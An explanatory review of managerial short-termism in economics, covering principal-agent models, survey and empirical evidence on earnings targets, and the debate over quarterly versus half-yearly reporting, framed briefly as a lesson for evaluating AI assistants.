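# Managerial short-termism and incentive horizons: evidence from human delegation and its lessons for evaluating AI assistants

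## Why an agent may favour the near term

Managerial short-termism is the tendency of people who run something on behalf of others to choose what looks good soon over what is worth more in the end. Critics have accused publicly traded companies of it since the late 1970s, and economists still disagree about how common it is and how much it costs. *Corporate Short-Termism* (Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found only a fragmented understanding of its causes and effects, partly because it is so hard to measure. Company managers are the people most often accused of it, but fund managers, bankers, teachers and doctors also work for people who judge them before the full results are in. The same is true of AI assistants, because part of their training rewards answers that people, or models of people's judgements, rate highly, usually before anyone has acted on the advice.

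Economists call someone who acts for others an agent, and the person or group whose interests the work should serve the principal. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, attributes the difficulty in this relationship to the fact that the two sides' interests can differ and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. The principal therefore relies on some measure of performance, and the measures that are readily available are often of early results.

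Suppose an owner who lives abroad (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to look after a small block of flats. The owner can see only the net rent that reaches the bank each quarter. This is a near-term signal, an early measure that stands in for later results, such as the state of the building in ten years. Every January the owner sets the manager's bonus based on the past twelve months of rent, a period called the evaluation window. The manager's contract ends in three years, and nothing that happens to the building afterwards will affect her pay, so her incentive horizon is three years. The window and the horizon need not match, since an owner could review the rent every January and still hold back part of the bonus for a decade.

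Now suppose a gutter leaks. The repair would cost £400, which would come out of this year's net rent. The manager leaves the gutter alone, even though the roof timbers will rot and the owner will have to pay £3,000 in five years.

That is short-termism, or myopia, in the strict sense, which means choosing an action that looks better soon but is worth less to the principal over the whole period that matters to them. Other behaviour can resemble it, such as an agent serving a principal who really is impatient. An owner who needs cash for an operation may tell the manager to put off all repairs, and a manager who obeys is serving the owner well, even if the roof deteriorates. Without such a need, the owner would have to discount the future at about 50% a year to prefer £400 now to £3,000 in five years. Shareholders can be impatient too. In a model described on VoxEU, a site for summaries of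 economic research, a rise of one percentage point in the discount rate of impatient shareholders lowers the total value of a firm by about 2.5%, and lenders lose proportionally more than shareholders. This loss comes from the principals' own preferences, so making the agent more faithful to those preferences would not remove it.

A bad outcome may come from an honest mistake rather than myopia. The manager may have inspected the gutter and thought it would hold, in which case she needs a better surveyor and her bonus scheme may be fine. A quick project can also be a good one. Repainting an empty flat so that it lets for more next month pays off early and costs the owner nothing later. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, describes firms that do best by sticking to short projects, because long ones give managers more room to enrich themselves.

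The most important confusion in public debate is between short-termism and harm to outsiders. If the manager dumps the building's rubbish on a neighbour's land year after year, the owner gains in both the short run and the long run, while the neighbour is harmed. Roe (2022), in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that firms pollute and mistreat employees mostly because the harm falls on someone else, and that a firm with a very long horizon could go on doing so for decades. If so, lengthening horizons would not solve these problems.

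### Stein's model of hidden borrowing

An obvious objection to the gutter example is that owners will come to expect skimping on repairs if it is common. They will then discount a high rent figure, so the manager will have nothing to gain by skimping.

Many economists in the 1980s thought that the stock market would prevent managerial short-termism. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers who cared about their share price would not be myopic, since inflated earnings could not fool investors for long. He expected myopia only where managers held few shares and drew bonuses that depended on accounting earnings, or where they misunderstood what determines share values. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this argument fails even if investors are perfectly rational.

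In Stein's model, a company's underlying earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and neither the manager nor the investors can see the two separately. Investors see only the reported total. A higher total today is a fair reason to expect higher earnings later, so the share price rises with it. But the manager can raise this year's reported earnings by reducing next year's. She might sell an asset too early, cut client service that would have built loyalty, or set prices so high that the company loses market share. Investors cannot detect this, because money spent on long-term client relations looks like any other operating cost in the accounts.

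When a manager borrows from the company's future, the first unit costs the company only the return that shareholders require anyway, but each further unit costs more because the manager has to sacrifice better and better projects to get it. Myopia differs from plain impatience because the company gives up more of the future than its shareholders' own discount rate could justify.

Stein lists several reasons the manager might care about today's share price. She may be about to sell shares, the company may need to issue new ones, her pay may depend on the price, or a bidder may force her to sell at the current market price.

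Investors estimate how much a manager in her position will borrow from future earnings and subtract it from the reported figure, so the share price is right. As the finance economist Katharina Lewellen told the Tuck School of Business, where she teaches, "the CEO knows that the market knows." The manager borrows anyway, because investors will subtract the same amount whether or not she does. Economists call this signal jamming, a costly effort to improve a signal even though observers expect the effort and discount the signal accordingly.

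A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the trap works. Let the manager put weight *w* on today's share price and 1 − *w* on the company's long-run value. Each unit of reported earnings adds *m* to the price. Borrowing an amount *b* costs the company *k·b²/2* in long-run value. If investors expect borrowing of *b\** and subtract it, the manager chooses *b* to maximise

*w·m·(b − b\*) − (1 − w)·k·b²/2*

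An extra unit of borrowing gains her *w·m* through the price and costs her *(1 − w)·k·b* through long-run value. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

*b = w·m / ((1 − w)·k)*

Her best choice does not depend on *b\**, the amount that investors expect her to borrow and so subtract. Investors are therefore right only if they expect her to borrow exactly this amount.

Set *m* = 5 and *k* = 1. A manager with *w* = 0.2 borrows 1.25, and the company loses 0.78. Her own payoffs look like this:

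| | Investors expect no borrowing | Investors expect 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| She borrows nothing | 0 | −1.25 |
| She borrows 1.25 | +0.63 | −0.63 |

(The table leaves out any reduction in the share price for the expected long-run loss. That reduction depends only on what investors expect, so it does not affect her choice.)

She does better by borrowing in either column. If she alone stops while the market expects 1.25, she reports 1.25 less than investors expected. They read the gap as bad news about the business, and the price falls by 6.25. Everyone would prefer the top left cell, but if investors took reported earnings at face value, she would have a reason to inflate them. Stein therefore compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

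With *w* = 0.1 she borrows 0.56 and the company loses 0.15. Halving the weight on today's price cuts the loss by four-fifths because the loss grows with the square of the borrowing. If real costs grow in roughly this way, even a modest reduction in managers' concern with the current price would be worthwhile. But both this growth pattern and the near-zero cost of the first bit of borrowing are assumptions. The second guarantees some short-termism whenever *w* is above zero, though the amount could be trivial.

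Stein's full formula raises the same question of size. There the manager borrows until the cost, in next year's earnings, of reporting one more unit now reaches

*[(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + π·α/r]*

where *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the share of her stock that she will sell at today's price, and *α* is the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. With *r* at 10%, *α* at one half and *π* at 0.2, the result is 2.75. She would give up 2.75 next year to report 1 more today, when shareholders would want her to give up no more than 1.10. That amounts to demanding a return of 175% on new projects, which is hard to believe of any actual company. The model is more useful for the direction of the effect, and for where to look for it.

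The incentive to favour the near term should be strongest where current earnings are a good guide to future ones. A young biotechnology firm with no product yet has little to gain from a better quarter. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A mature manufacturer has much more to gain from raising its current earnings.

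Against this view, Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which he took to mean that managers had no reason to hold investment back. Stein has a good reply. If myopic managers set too high a standard for accepting projects, any project they do announce must be excellent, and the share price should rise. The price rise is therefore consistent with both views. Stein also warns that ordinary accounting data may miss the damage, because myopic managers are least likely to cut spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, since the harm it predicts is hard to observe.

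### Careers and unmeasured work

An agent who owns no shares can still favour the near term, because present results affect future jobs, clients and pay. Economists call these effects career concerns. Narayanan (1985) studied a manager who knows things about her own decisions that shareholders do not. She may pick a project with quick profits over a better one with slow profits, because early success builds her reputation and raises her wages sooner. The temptation is weaker if she has more experience, a longer contract or a job in a riskier firm.

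The best-known account is *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), which dates from 1982. In it, a manager's output depends on talent, effort and luck, and nobody knows her talent, including her. Employers use her record to judge what she will produce, and pay her accordingly. She therefore works harder to look able. Employers allow for the extra work, so she has to keep it up, "as in a rat race", because slackening would make her look less able than she is. The pressure is greatest early in her career, when employers know least about her talent.

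This is also signal jamming, but here the hidden action is useful work, and the firm keeps the output. Under narrow conditions, where the manager's talent keeps changing and she cares as much about later pay as present pay, she works exactly as hard as she should. But in the same paper, a cautious manager avoids projects that would reveal whether she has talent, even when they are good for the firm. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, later corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged. Career concerns can therefore help or hurt the principal, depending on what the agent does to impress.

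A further reason is that tasks compete for the agent's attention. The manager of the flats has to bring in rent and look after the building, and the owner can measure only the first. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that, in the simplest case where both tasks draw on the same limited time, any bonus on rent, however small, pulls all her effort away from the building, because she puts each hour where it pays best. If the building matters enough, the owner does best to pay a flat wage, even though the rent figures are accurate and the manager would respond eagerly to a bonus. This result assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without extra reward and will divide it as the principal asks.

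Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that is not measured, and they use this to explain some everyday contracts. Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant, because the builder would earn it by neglecting careful work that no contract can specify. Fast-food restaurant managers employed by the company typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees in the same chains keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, but they also own the long-run value of the business and so have a reason to protect it. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that it leads them to neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests do not capture.

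The result weakens, and can reverse, when work on one task helps with the other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, rewarding the first encourages both. A strong reward for a near-term signal is harmful when the measured work competes with unmeasured work, and long-run value very often cannot be measured yet.

### Two tests

All this gives agents reasons to favour the near term. For any particular group of agents, we still need to check whether the signal changed what they did and whether that change harmed the people they serve.

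Showing that the signal changed behaviour requires comparing agents under more and less pressure from it, or the same agents at different times. A rotten roof isn't enough, since the manager may have misjudged the gutter. Showing that the change did harm is more difficult, because it may have been an improvement. Stein gives the example of companies bought out largely with borrowed money, which tend to cut both costs and investment afterwards. Someone who shares Jensen's view would see managers giving up wasteful pet projects. Stein suspects that some good projects were cut too. Higher profit margins in the next accounts would be consistent with either explanation.

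Policy arguments can depend on the difference between whether managers favour short-term targets and whether doing so harms long-term value. In July 2026 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group with members from finance, business, law and universities, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to oppose a plan to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. One study in dispute, by Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues, had found that managers in the European Union made more decisions aimed at quarterly earnings targets after quarterly disclosure became compulsory. The Committee accepted that finding but replied that the study had not shown any harm to long-term value.

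## Finance chiefs and the quarterly earnings target

Listed companies in the United States report their profits every three months, and investors look first at earnings per share, which is the profit divided by the number of shares. Stock analysts forecast this figure, and the press compares the reported figure with the consensus, which is the average or median forecast. Companies influence the consensus through guidance, their own statements about what they expect to earn.

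Much of the evidence on how executives see quarterly earnings targets comes from one study, *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more. They did most of this work in late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Among executives at public companies that analysts follow, 85% said that earnings in the same quarter of the previous year were an important benchmark, and 74% said the same of the analysts' consensus forecast. The two benchmarks mattered about equally at companies with many analysts or a lot of guidance. Companies can influence the consensus, unlike last year's earnings. About 81% of the companies gave analysts at least some guidance, and most interviewees steered analysts towards a forecast below the company's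 internal target so that the company could beat the forecast.

Analysts could learn to raise their forecasts in response, but the interviewees thought analysts had little wish to, because an analyst is embarrassed when a company falls short of the forecast. Many finance chiefs still disliked guidance because it fixed attention on the next quarter. Several were thinking of dropping it, which a company can do even where the law requires quarterly reports. Only two of the 20 companies had stopped giving guidance, and both had reported losses for several quarters.

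### What a miss costs

Executives fear a miss mainly because of what investors will infer from it. In the survey, 81% said that a miss creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, and 60% said that outsiders might suspect unknown problems. One finance chief compared a miss to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes that there are "hundreds behind the walls". Several interviewees took it for granted that every company manages its earnings, by which they meant timing spending and projects to keep profit steady and on target, not committing fraud. If any sound company can find an extra cent this way, one that fails to find it must be in trouble.

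This is close to the trap in Stein's model, in which investors expect managers to borrow from future earnings, so a manager who stops doing so looks worse than she is. A few interviewees added that the share price falls sharply after a miss but barely responds to how far a company beats its target. That gives managers a reason to save part of a good quarter's profit for a bad one.

Executives also worry about their own careers. Some 77% said meeting benchmarks helps the management team's reputation, while only 40% said it helps employees earn bonuses. One interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) later found some basis for this fear in data on chief executives and finance chiefs. Those whose companies narrowly met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those whose companies narrowly missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less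 likely to leave in the following year. The average departure rate was 12.3%, so most executives stay after a narrow miss.

### What executives said they would give up

Nearly all the executives preferred smooth earnings to bumpy ones, even when cash flows were the same. Graham and colleagues asked them how large "a sacrifice in value" their firms would make to avoid a bumpy path, and 52% said small, 24% moderate and 2% large. The paper's abstract combines these answers into a single figure of 78%, but two-thirds of those executives chose "small", which the question did not define.

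In another question, the quarter is nearly over and the company looks likely to fall short of its earnings target. The executives said which steps, all within accounting rules, their company might take:

| Possible step | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
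| Book revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | 40.4% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3% |
| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | 20.2% |
| Buy back shares | 12.4% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 7.9% |

The first line is weaker evidence of short-termism than it looks, because some advertising and maintenance may not be worth the money. The second line is stronger evidence, since those executives accepted that the delay would cost something, but it is easy to overstate. In the abstract of a working-paper version, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) states that 55% of managers would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the consensus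 earnings forecast. The published answers show only that they would delay a project at a small cost.

Another question, which isolates the effect of the target more cleanly, describes a company that needs a 12% return on its investments and late in the quarter finds a project offering 16% at the same risk. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average when the company would otherwise earn $2.00 and could still meet the forecast, but at 59% when it would otherwise earn exactly $1.90 and the project would make it miss.

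The project is identical in both cases, so the 21-point drop is the survey's best measure of the target's effect. In the second case, about a third of executives thought their company more likely to reject the project than accept it. Executives put the chance of acceptance at 56% on average in companies that gave a lot of guidance, and 64% in those that gave little.

The average chance fell again, to 52%, if the company was already 50 cents short, even though the target was now out of reach. This surprised Graham and colleagues. Some of the reluctance must have a source other than the target, perhaps a wish not to make a bad quarter look worse.

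The table also shows that executives would rather change the company's operations than its accounting, even though an accounting adjustment usually costs shareholders less than a cancelled project. One reason is that auditors can challenge an accounting choice more easily than a decision to postpone repairs. After Enron, executives also feared that a regulator might treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation. Roychowdhury (2006) points out in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* that a manager who relies on accounting alone may find at the year's end that the gap to the earnings target is too big to cover, when it is too late to cut spending. Executives may also find it easier to admit to postponing repairs than to adjusting the books.

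Interviewees described several such decisions. One company did "band aid" maintenance for years, although a single refurbishment would have been worth more. A research-intensive company had a "disinvestment trigger" that stopped worthwhile research whenever earnings seemed likely to fall below the guided range. Another firm made an unexpected gain of $400 million and paid for financial contracts that spread it over ten quarters.

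Executives have no obvious reason to invent such behaviour, so there may be more of it than they admit. But only about one in ten of those approached responded, and some may have repeated what they learned at business school. Answers to hypothetical questions also don't show how often the situation arises or how much money is at stake. Most executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil. If missing the target would set off a damaging fall in the share price, a small sacrifice to avoid it could serve the shareholders, given how everyone else behaves.

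### What companies do near the target

Economists call it real earnings management when a company changes its operations, rather than its accounting, to reach a target. Roychowdhury looked for three forms of it: offering discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward, cutting discretionary spending, and making more goods than the company expects to sell.

The last of these raises reported profit by moving fixed costs into unsold stock. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of £1 million and sells 10,000 units a year. If it makes 10,000, each unit carries £100 of fixed cost. If it makes 12,500, each carries £80, and the accounts deduct only the cost of the units sold from this year's profit. Reported profit rises by £200,000, as long as storage and extra running costs do not offset the gain. The other £200,000 of fixed cost is recorded in the value of the 2,500 unsold units, which the company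 also had to pay to make.

To detect such tricks, Roychowdhury estimated the normal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending for a company with given sales, then looked at companies that had reported a very small annual profit, since these were the most likely to have used the tricks to avoid a loss. The study found evidence of all three methods, though less where sophisticated investors held the shares. The evidence was weaker for companies trying to reach analysts' forecasts.

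Researchers typically treat the costs of a company's industry peers as normal and measure the manipulation as the gap between those costs and the company's own, so a company with an unusual strategy can look like a manipulator (Srivastava, 2019). A company that barely breaks even may also be discounting because business is poor. Roychowdhury tested that explanation in several ways and found that manipulation fit the evidence better.

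Terry's threshold comparison relies less on a model of normal spending. Terry compared large US companies whose annual profits just met the analysts' forecast with those that just missed it, using a sample of about 1,500 companies between 1990 and 2018. From 2003 to 2018, companies just met the forecast about 1.8 times as often as they just missed it. Research and development (R&D) spending had grown 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, and selling and administrative spending, which includes advertising, had grown 3.5 points less.

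Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. We should expect this if the target is the cause. Accounting rules deduct research spending from this year's profit in full but spread the cost of a machine over its life, so cancelling a machine purchase does little to raise this year's profit. Growth in new patents over the next four years was also 23 points lower in the companies just above the line, so they had probably not just relabelled their research budgets.

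Comparing companies that just met their earnings target with companies that just missed it would normally be like comparing students who scored 51 and 49 in an exam with a pass mark of 50. If luck separates the two groups, they are otherwise alike, and any later difference between them comes from passing. But managers have a good idea of where profits will land and can raise them enough to meet the target, so companies choose which group they end up in.

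Terry therefore says that the gaps are a way of detecting manipulation, not the effect of meeting a target. Companies cut research for many innocent reasons, and each cut raises profits a little, but there is no reason for innocent cuts to bunch on one side of the analysts' forecast.

The selection also makes companies that just meet their earnings target look better than they otherwise would. In Terry's model, companies with good prospects have larger research budgets and can more easily find the last few dollars they need, so they are over-represented in this group. This may explain some of the better pay and job security of the group's executives.

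The size of the gap also doesn't measure the harm. A manager who cannot predict profits exactly will cut research as a precaution and may miss the target anyway. Companies on both sides of the target will then have cut research, so the gap between them shrinks. When Terry made profits harder for managers to predict in the model, the gap at the target narrowed while the harm to growth increased.

### Buybacks that add a cent

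Few of the surveyed executives said that their company might buy back shares to reach a target, but later research suggests that companies do. A buyback raises earnings per share by reducing the number of shares, but it is an expensive way to gain a cent. For example, a company with 100 million shares at $150 each that is about to report earnings of $1.89 a share would have to spend about $79 million to reach the $1.90 analysts expect. The full amount would be higher because the company would also lose interest on the cash.

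Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The real effects of share repurchases*, calculated what each company would have earned per share without a buyback. Companies that would have just missed the forecast were far more likely to make a buyback that raised earnings per share than those that would have just beaten it. This design deals with part of the selection problem, because the buyback doesn't affect whether a company is classed as above or below the forecast, but managers could still have used other methods to change earnings beforehand. Mante (2016), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases (Digest Summary)*, reports that the companies that would have just missed tended to reduce capital spending, employment and R&D over the four quarters after the buyback.

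Someone who shares Jensen's view could welcome those cuts, because the companies might have given up projects that were not worth having. Kronlund acknowledges in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* that buybacks are often a good way to return spare cash, since the shares of cash-rich companies tend to rise when they announce buybacks.

Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used census data on individual plants and found that the incentive to make such buybacks lowered productivity, both in the plants and in the company as a whole. If the companies had cut only waste, productivity should have risen. The study attributes the fall to lower investment in productivity-raising technology and poor allocation of resources between plants. Union agreements and a shortage of finance can make this allocation worse, because they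 stop a company from making cuts where they would do the least damage.

This is better evidence of harm than the survey or the research cuts alone, though it covers only one way of reaching a target. The evidence on innovation is less settled. *Innovation Under Pressure*, which uses the same buyback comparison to study companies' later innovation, describes earlier findings on short-term pressure as mixed.

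### The cost to growth

Terry also estimated what profit targets cost the whole economy, using a model in which managers like research too much because running a big programme brings them prestige. They treat a dollar of research as if it cost about 91 cents. The board knows this and lets them suffer when they miss a profit target. Research makes a miss more likely, so the pressure adds about 2.4 cents to what a dollar of research seems to cost them. Managers still spend more on research than shareholders would like, but less than they would without the pressure.

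On these estimates, pressure to meet targets raises the value of the average company by about 1.25%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the pressure harms shareholders, because the model assumes that boards choose the amount of pressure that makes their company most valuable, which makes a benefit almost certain. The data determine how large the benefit is under that assumption, but they do not test whether boards choose so well or whether managers overspend on research.

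The economy loses even though shareholders gain, because part of the benefit of a firm's research goes to its customers and to other companies that build on it. Terry puts the loss at about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, so an economy growing at 2% would grow at 2.05% without the pressure. After five years, output would be about 0.25% higher. Variations on the model give losses between 0.02 and 0.06 points. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2017), an earlier draft, put the loss at 0.1% a year, so the estimate halved as the model developed.

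In this account the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, so it is closer to Roe's polluting firm than to the neglected gutter. Paying managers to serve their shareholders more faithfully would not fix it. The account instead strengthens the case for subsidising research.

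## Reporting twice a year instead of four times

If quarterly targets lead managers to put off worthwhile projects, an obvious remedy is to publish results less often. Governments have both raised and lowered the required frequency. The United States went from annual to half-yearly to quarterly reports between 1934 and 1970, while the European Union required companies to publish some information every quarter and later dropped the rule. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting American companies report twice a year. Such changes help researchers test whether agents plan further ahead when their principals check results less often.

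### What an early report does

In *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2012; journal version 2014) present a model in which frequent reports do both good and harm. A manager has private but imperfect news about business conditions and can invest in a long project, a short project or nothing. The two projects cost the same, and neither is worth its cost if conditions are bad. The long one is always worth more, but the short one brings in more cash at first. Investors know less than the manager about conditions and about her choice, so they have to judge the company from its reported results.

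The manager here acts only in the interest of her current shareholders. They will all sell before the project ends, some of them early, so they care about the share price on the day they sell.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the two effects. Each project costs 100, and investors think a company that invests has a 75% chance of being in good conditions.

| | Long project | Short project |
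|---|---|---|
| Value in good conditions | 150 | 140 |
| Value in bad conditions | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of a strong first quarter in good conditions | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a strong first quarter in bad conditions | 20% | 50% |

The long project is worth 125 on average and the short one 115. Suppose investors assume the manager has chosen the long one. After a strong first quarter, they put the chance of good conditions at 90% and pay 140. After a weak one, they put it at 60% and pay 110. The long project produces a strong quarter half the time, so the early price averages 125. If she secretly picks the short project, a strong quarter comes 80% of the time and the early price averages 134. On average, shareholders who sell early gain 9 and those who stay for the full value lose 10. She will pick the short project if more than about 53% of them are going to sell early.

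Investors can work this out too, so they will expect the short project and pay only 115 on average. But a manager who went back to the long project would get an average early price of about 101. This is the same trap as in Stein's model, here caused by the reporting calendar. Without a first-quarter report, the early price could not depend on first-quarter results, and the manager would have no reason to give up the long project.

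The early report also makes bad projects less tempting. Suppose a manager privately puts the chance of good conditions at only 30%. Her long project would cost 100 and be worth 80, so she should not invest. But if she does and investors see no early results, they will pay 125 for the company, and shareholders who sell early will profit at the buyers' expense. A first-quarter report lowers the average early price to about 120, which reduces that profit.

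In this model, impatient shareholders cause harm only if investors can't see which project the manager has chosen. If they could, the share price would immediately reflect the long-term project's higher value. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation objects that the model leaves out analysts, activist investors and the financial press, who might notice short-termism and discourage it. This is a fair objection, so evidence is needed to determine the size of the effect.

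Laboratory evidence supports the harm from frequent reporting more than the benefit. Bhojraj and Libby (2005), whose experiment Gigler and colleagues cite, found that experienced financial managers became myopic when they faced both intense pressure from the share price and frequent reports. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a later experiment, found that frequent reports made managers modestly more short-termist and did not stop them from investing too much. Letting managers announce nonbinding plans reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent.

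### American companies made to report more often

The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed for quarterly reports since the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90% of its active domestic companies published them. The American Stock Exchange began to push for them only in 1962. So when each SEC requirement took effect, some companies had to change while others were already reporting quarterly.

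Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017; journal version 2018) used this natural experiment in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*. They found 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange made a company report more often, 397 of them moves to quarterly reports and 148 to half-yearly ones. They matched each company with one that already reported quarterly and was of similar size in the same broad industry, then followed both for up to five years before and after the change.

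Annual capital spending fell by 1.9% of total assets relative to the matched companies. The average company in the sample spent 8.9%, so this was a cut of about a fifth. The two groups' spending had moved in parallel in the two years before the change, and the fall lasted at least five years. The estimate covers buildings and equipment but not research, because more than 80% of the records lacked research figures.

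A fall in investment fits both sides of Gigler's model, since managers might have dropped bad projects or good ones that were slow to pay off. Kraft and colleagues tried to determine which had happened. If managers had cut only waste, their companies should have earned more from the assets that remained. Instead, three to five years after the change, return on assets was down by 1.4 percentage points and sales growth by 5.8 points, relative to the matched companies. The fall in investment also came almost entirely from industries where new plant and equipment takes longer to raise profits. Investment in those industries fell by between 2.5% and 3.2% of assets, while the fall elsewhere was too small to distinguish from zero.

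Neither test is decisive. The companies that had to change were more profitable and faster-growing than their matches beforehand and about the same afterwards, so part of the decline may be the ordinary slowing of successful companies. Controlling for companies' age and accumulated profits barely changed the result for investment, but the tests of profitability and growth did not include those controls. The difference between industries could also reflect waste, since a wasteful project may be easier to hide where nobody expects it to make money for years. Still, the evidence fits myopia better than it fits a cut in waste.

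Kraft and colleagues conclude only that myopia explains at least part of the fall in investment. They also tested whether closer monitoring by markets caused the fall, by stopping managers from pursuing private benefits and unchecked growth, and found that explanation less convincing than myopia. The Committee's letter to the SEC nevertheless says the study attributes the fall to closer monitoring, and its footnote for the claim cites another paper, by Stephen Hillegeist and colleagues (2026). The SEC correctly describes the finding as most consistent with myopic management.

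Their study is also an imperfect guide to the proposal. It groups moves to half-yearly reports with moves to quarterly ones, so it does not isolate the difference between two reports a year and four. It shows what happened when companies added reports, but removing them may not have the opposite effect. The SEC adds that investors, technology and competition between markets have changed dramatically since 1970.

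Hillegeist and colleagues, who used rule changes in the United States and the European Union, viewed frequent reports more favourably. Managers learn about their companies' prospects from the share price, which is a better guide when it reflects more information. As the Committee describes the results, companies' investment followed their share prices more closely after they began to report more often, and their profitability rose for up to five years. This is hard to reconcile with the falling return on assets that Kraft and colleagues found. Differences in the companies or the comparison groups might explain the conflict, but until someone resolves it, policy should not be based on either result alone.

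Other work on the American reforms is just as divided, and some of the conflicting findings come from the same researchers. Fu, Kraft and Zhang found in 2012 that more frequent reporting made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders, but in 2020 they found that it reduced innovation. Cheaper finance should encourage investment, so if both studies are right, something else must have discouraged it.

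### Europe tries a weaker rule

The European evidence is newer, but it concerns a much milder requirement. In 2004 the European Parliament rejected compulsory quarterly accounts, partly for fear of short-termism. The EU instead required "interim management statements" between half-yearly reports, in which companies described important events and their general financial position. It dropped this requirement in 2013.

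Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that companies required to move from half-yearly to quarterly disclosure under these rules did more real earnings management, including overproducing and cutting discretionary spending. Gigler and colleagues describe an early version of the study, in which the effect was strongest where shareholders had short horizons and analysts paid little attention. Kraft and colleagues point out that this is a different problem from the one they studied. Putting off buying microscopes until next quarter does less damage than abandoning a research programme for good.

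The United Kingdom required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no fall in investment when the requirement began. After it ended, few companies stopped issuing the statements, and those that did showed no statistically significant rise in capital spending, research or other long-term investment.

Britain's decision to let companies stop publishing quarterly statements is the closest thing to a trial of the American proposal, since it gave companies a choice. But it is a weak test of whether quarterly profit figures cause short-termism. Of the British companies that had to start publishing the statements, 94% included no quarterly sales or earnings, so most managers had no new figure to aim for. The companies that stopped did so by choice, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. There were also so few of them that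 even a worthwhile rise in investment could have gone undetected.

The comparison is cleaner in Singapore, where only companies above a certain market value had to report quarterly. Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies on either side of that threshold, much as Terry compared companies on either side of an earnings forecast. According to the SEC's summary, they found that quarterly reporting lowered the value of the smaller companies required to do it, but they found no sign of myopic investment. The cost of preparing the reports may be one reason for the lower value.

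### What investors lose

Investors who receive fewer reports from a company look for clues about it elsewhere, and Salman Arif and Emmanuel De George (2020) found that they read too much into those clues. When a company announces earnings, its competitors' share prices usually move as well. The share prices of companies that reported half-yearly were almost twice as sensitive to such announcements as those of companies that reported quarterly. These movements later partly reversed, so anyone who had to sell in the meantime got the wrong price.

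Less frequent reporting also favours investors with other sources of information, such as satellite pictures of shop car parks or records of card payments. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the information gap between investors widens by about 3.1% between earnings announcements. Reporting quarterly instead of half-yearly halves the time over which the gap can grow. Moving from half-yearly to quarterly reports also cut the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share, by 1.6%.

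That last saving is small for any one trade. If the spread is 10 cents a share, 1.6% of it is less than a fifth of a cent. The Committee calls it a meaningful improvement, and it may add up across a whole market, but it would not outweigh a fall in investment as large as the one Kraft and colleagues found. The two estimates are hard to compare, though, because the trading estimate comes from modern data and the investment estimate from the 1950s and 1960s.

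Evidence from Germany suggests larger losses. Behrmann and colleagues (2025) found that reduced quarterly disclosure on the Frankfurt exchange widened information gaps and lowered companies' value. The effects were strongest for large companies with many scattered shareholders, which fairly describes most of the American market by value.

### The SEC's proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The new form would cover the same kinds of information over six months, and an independent accountant would still review the figures. Companies would choose each year which system to use, but would still have to publish an annual report and announce major events within days. About 6,000 companies file quarterly reports and could use the option.

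The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) gives more prominence to lower costs than to short-termism. The SEC estimates that each company that switches would directly save $198,000 a year, and hopes that lower costs will encourage more companies to go public and stay public. It says that fewer reports could reduce managers' incentive to focus on the near term, but calls the evidence mixed. It also thinks that reporting less often is unlikely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that executive pay and earnings guidance may matter more.

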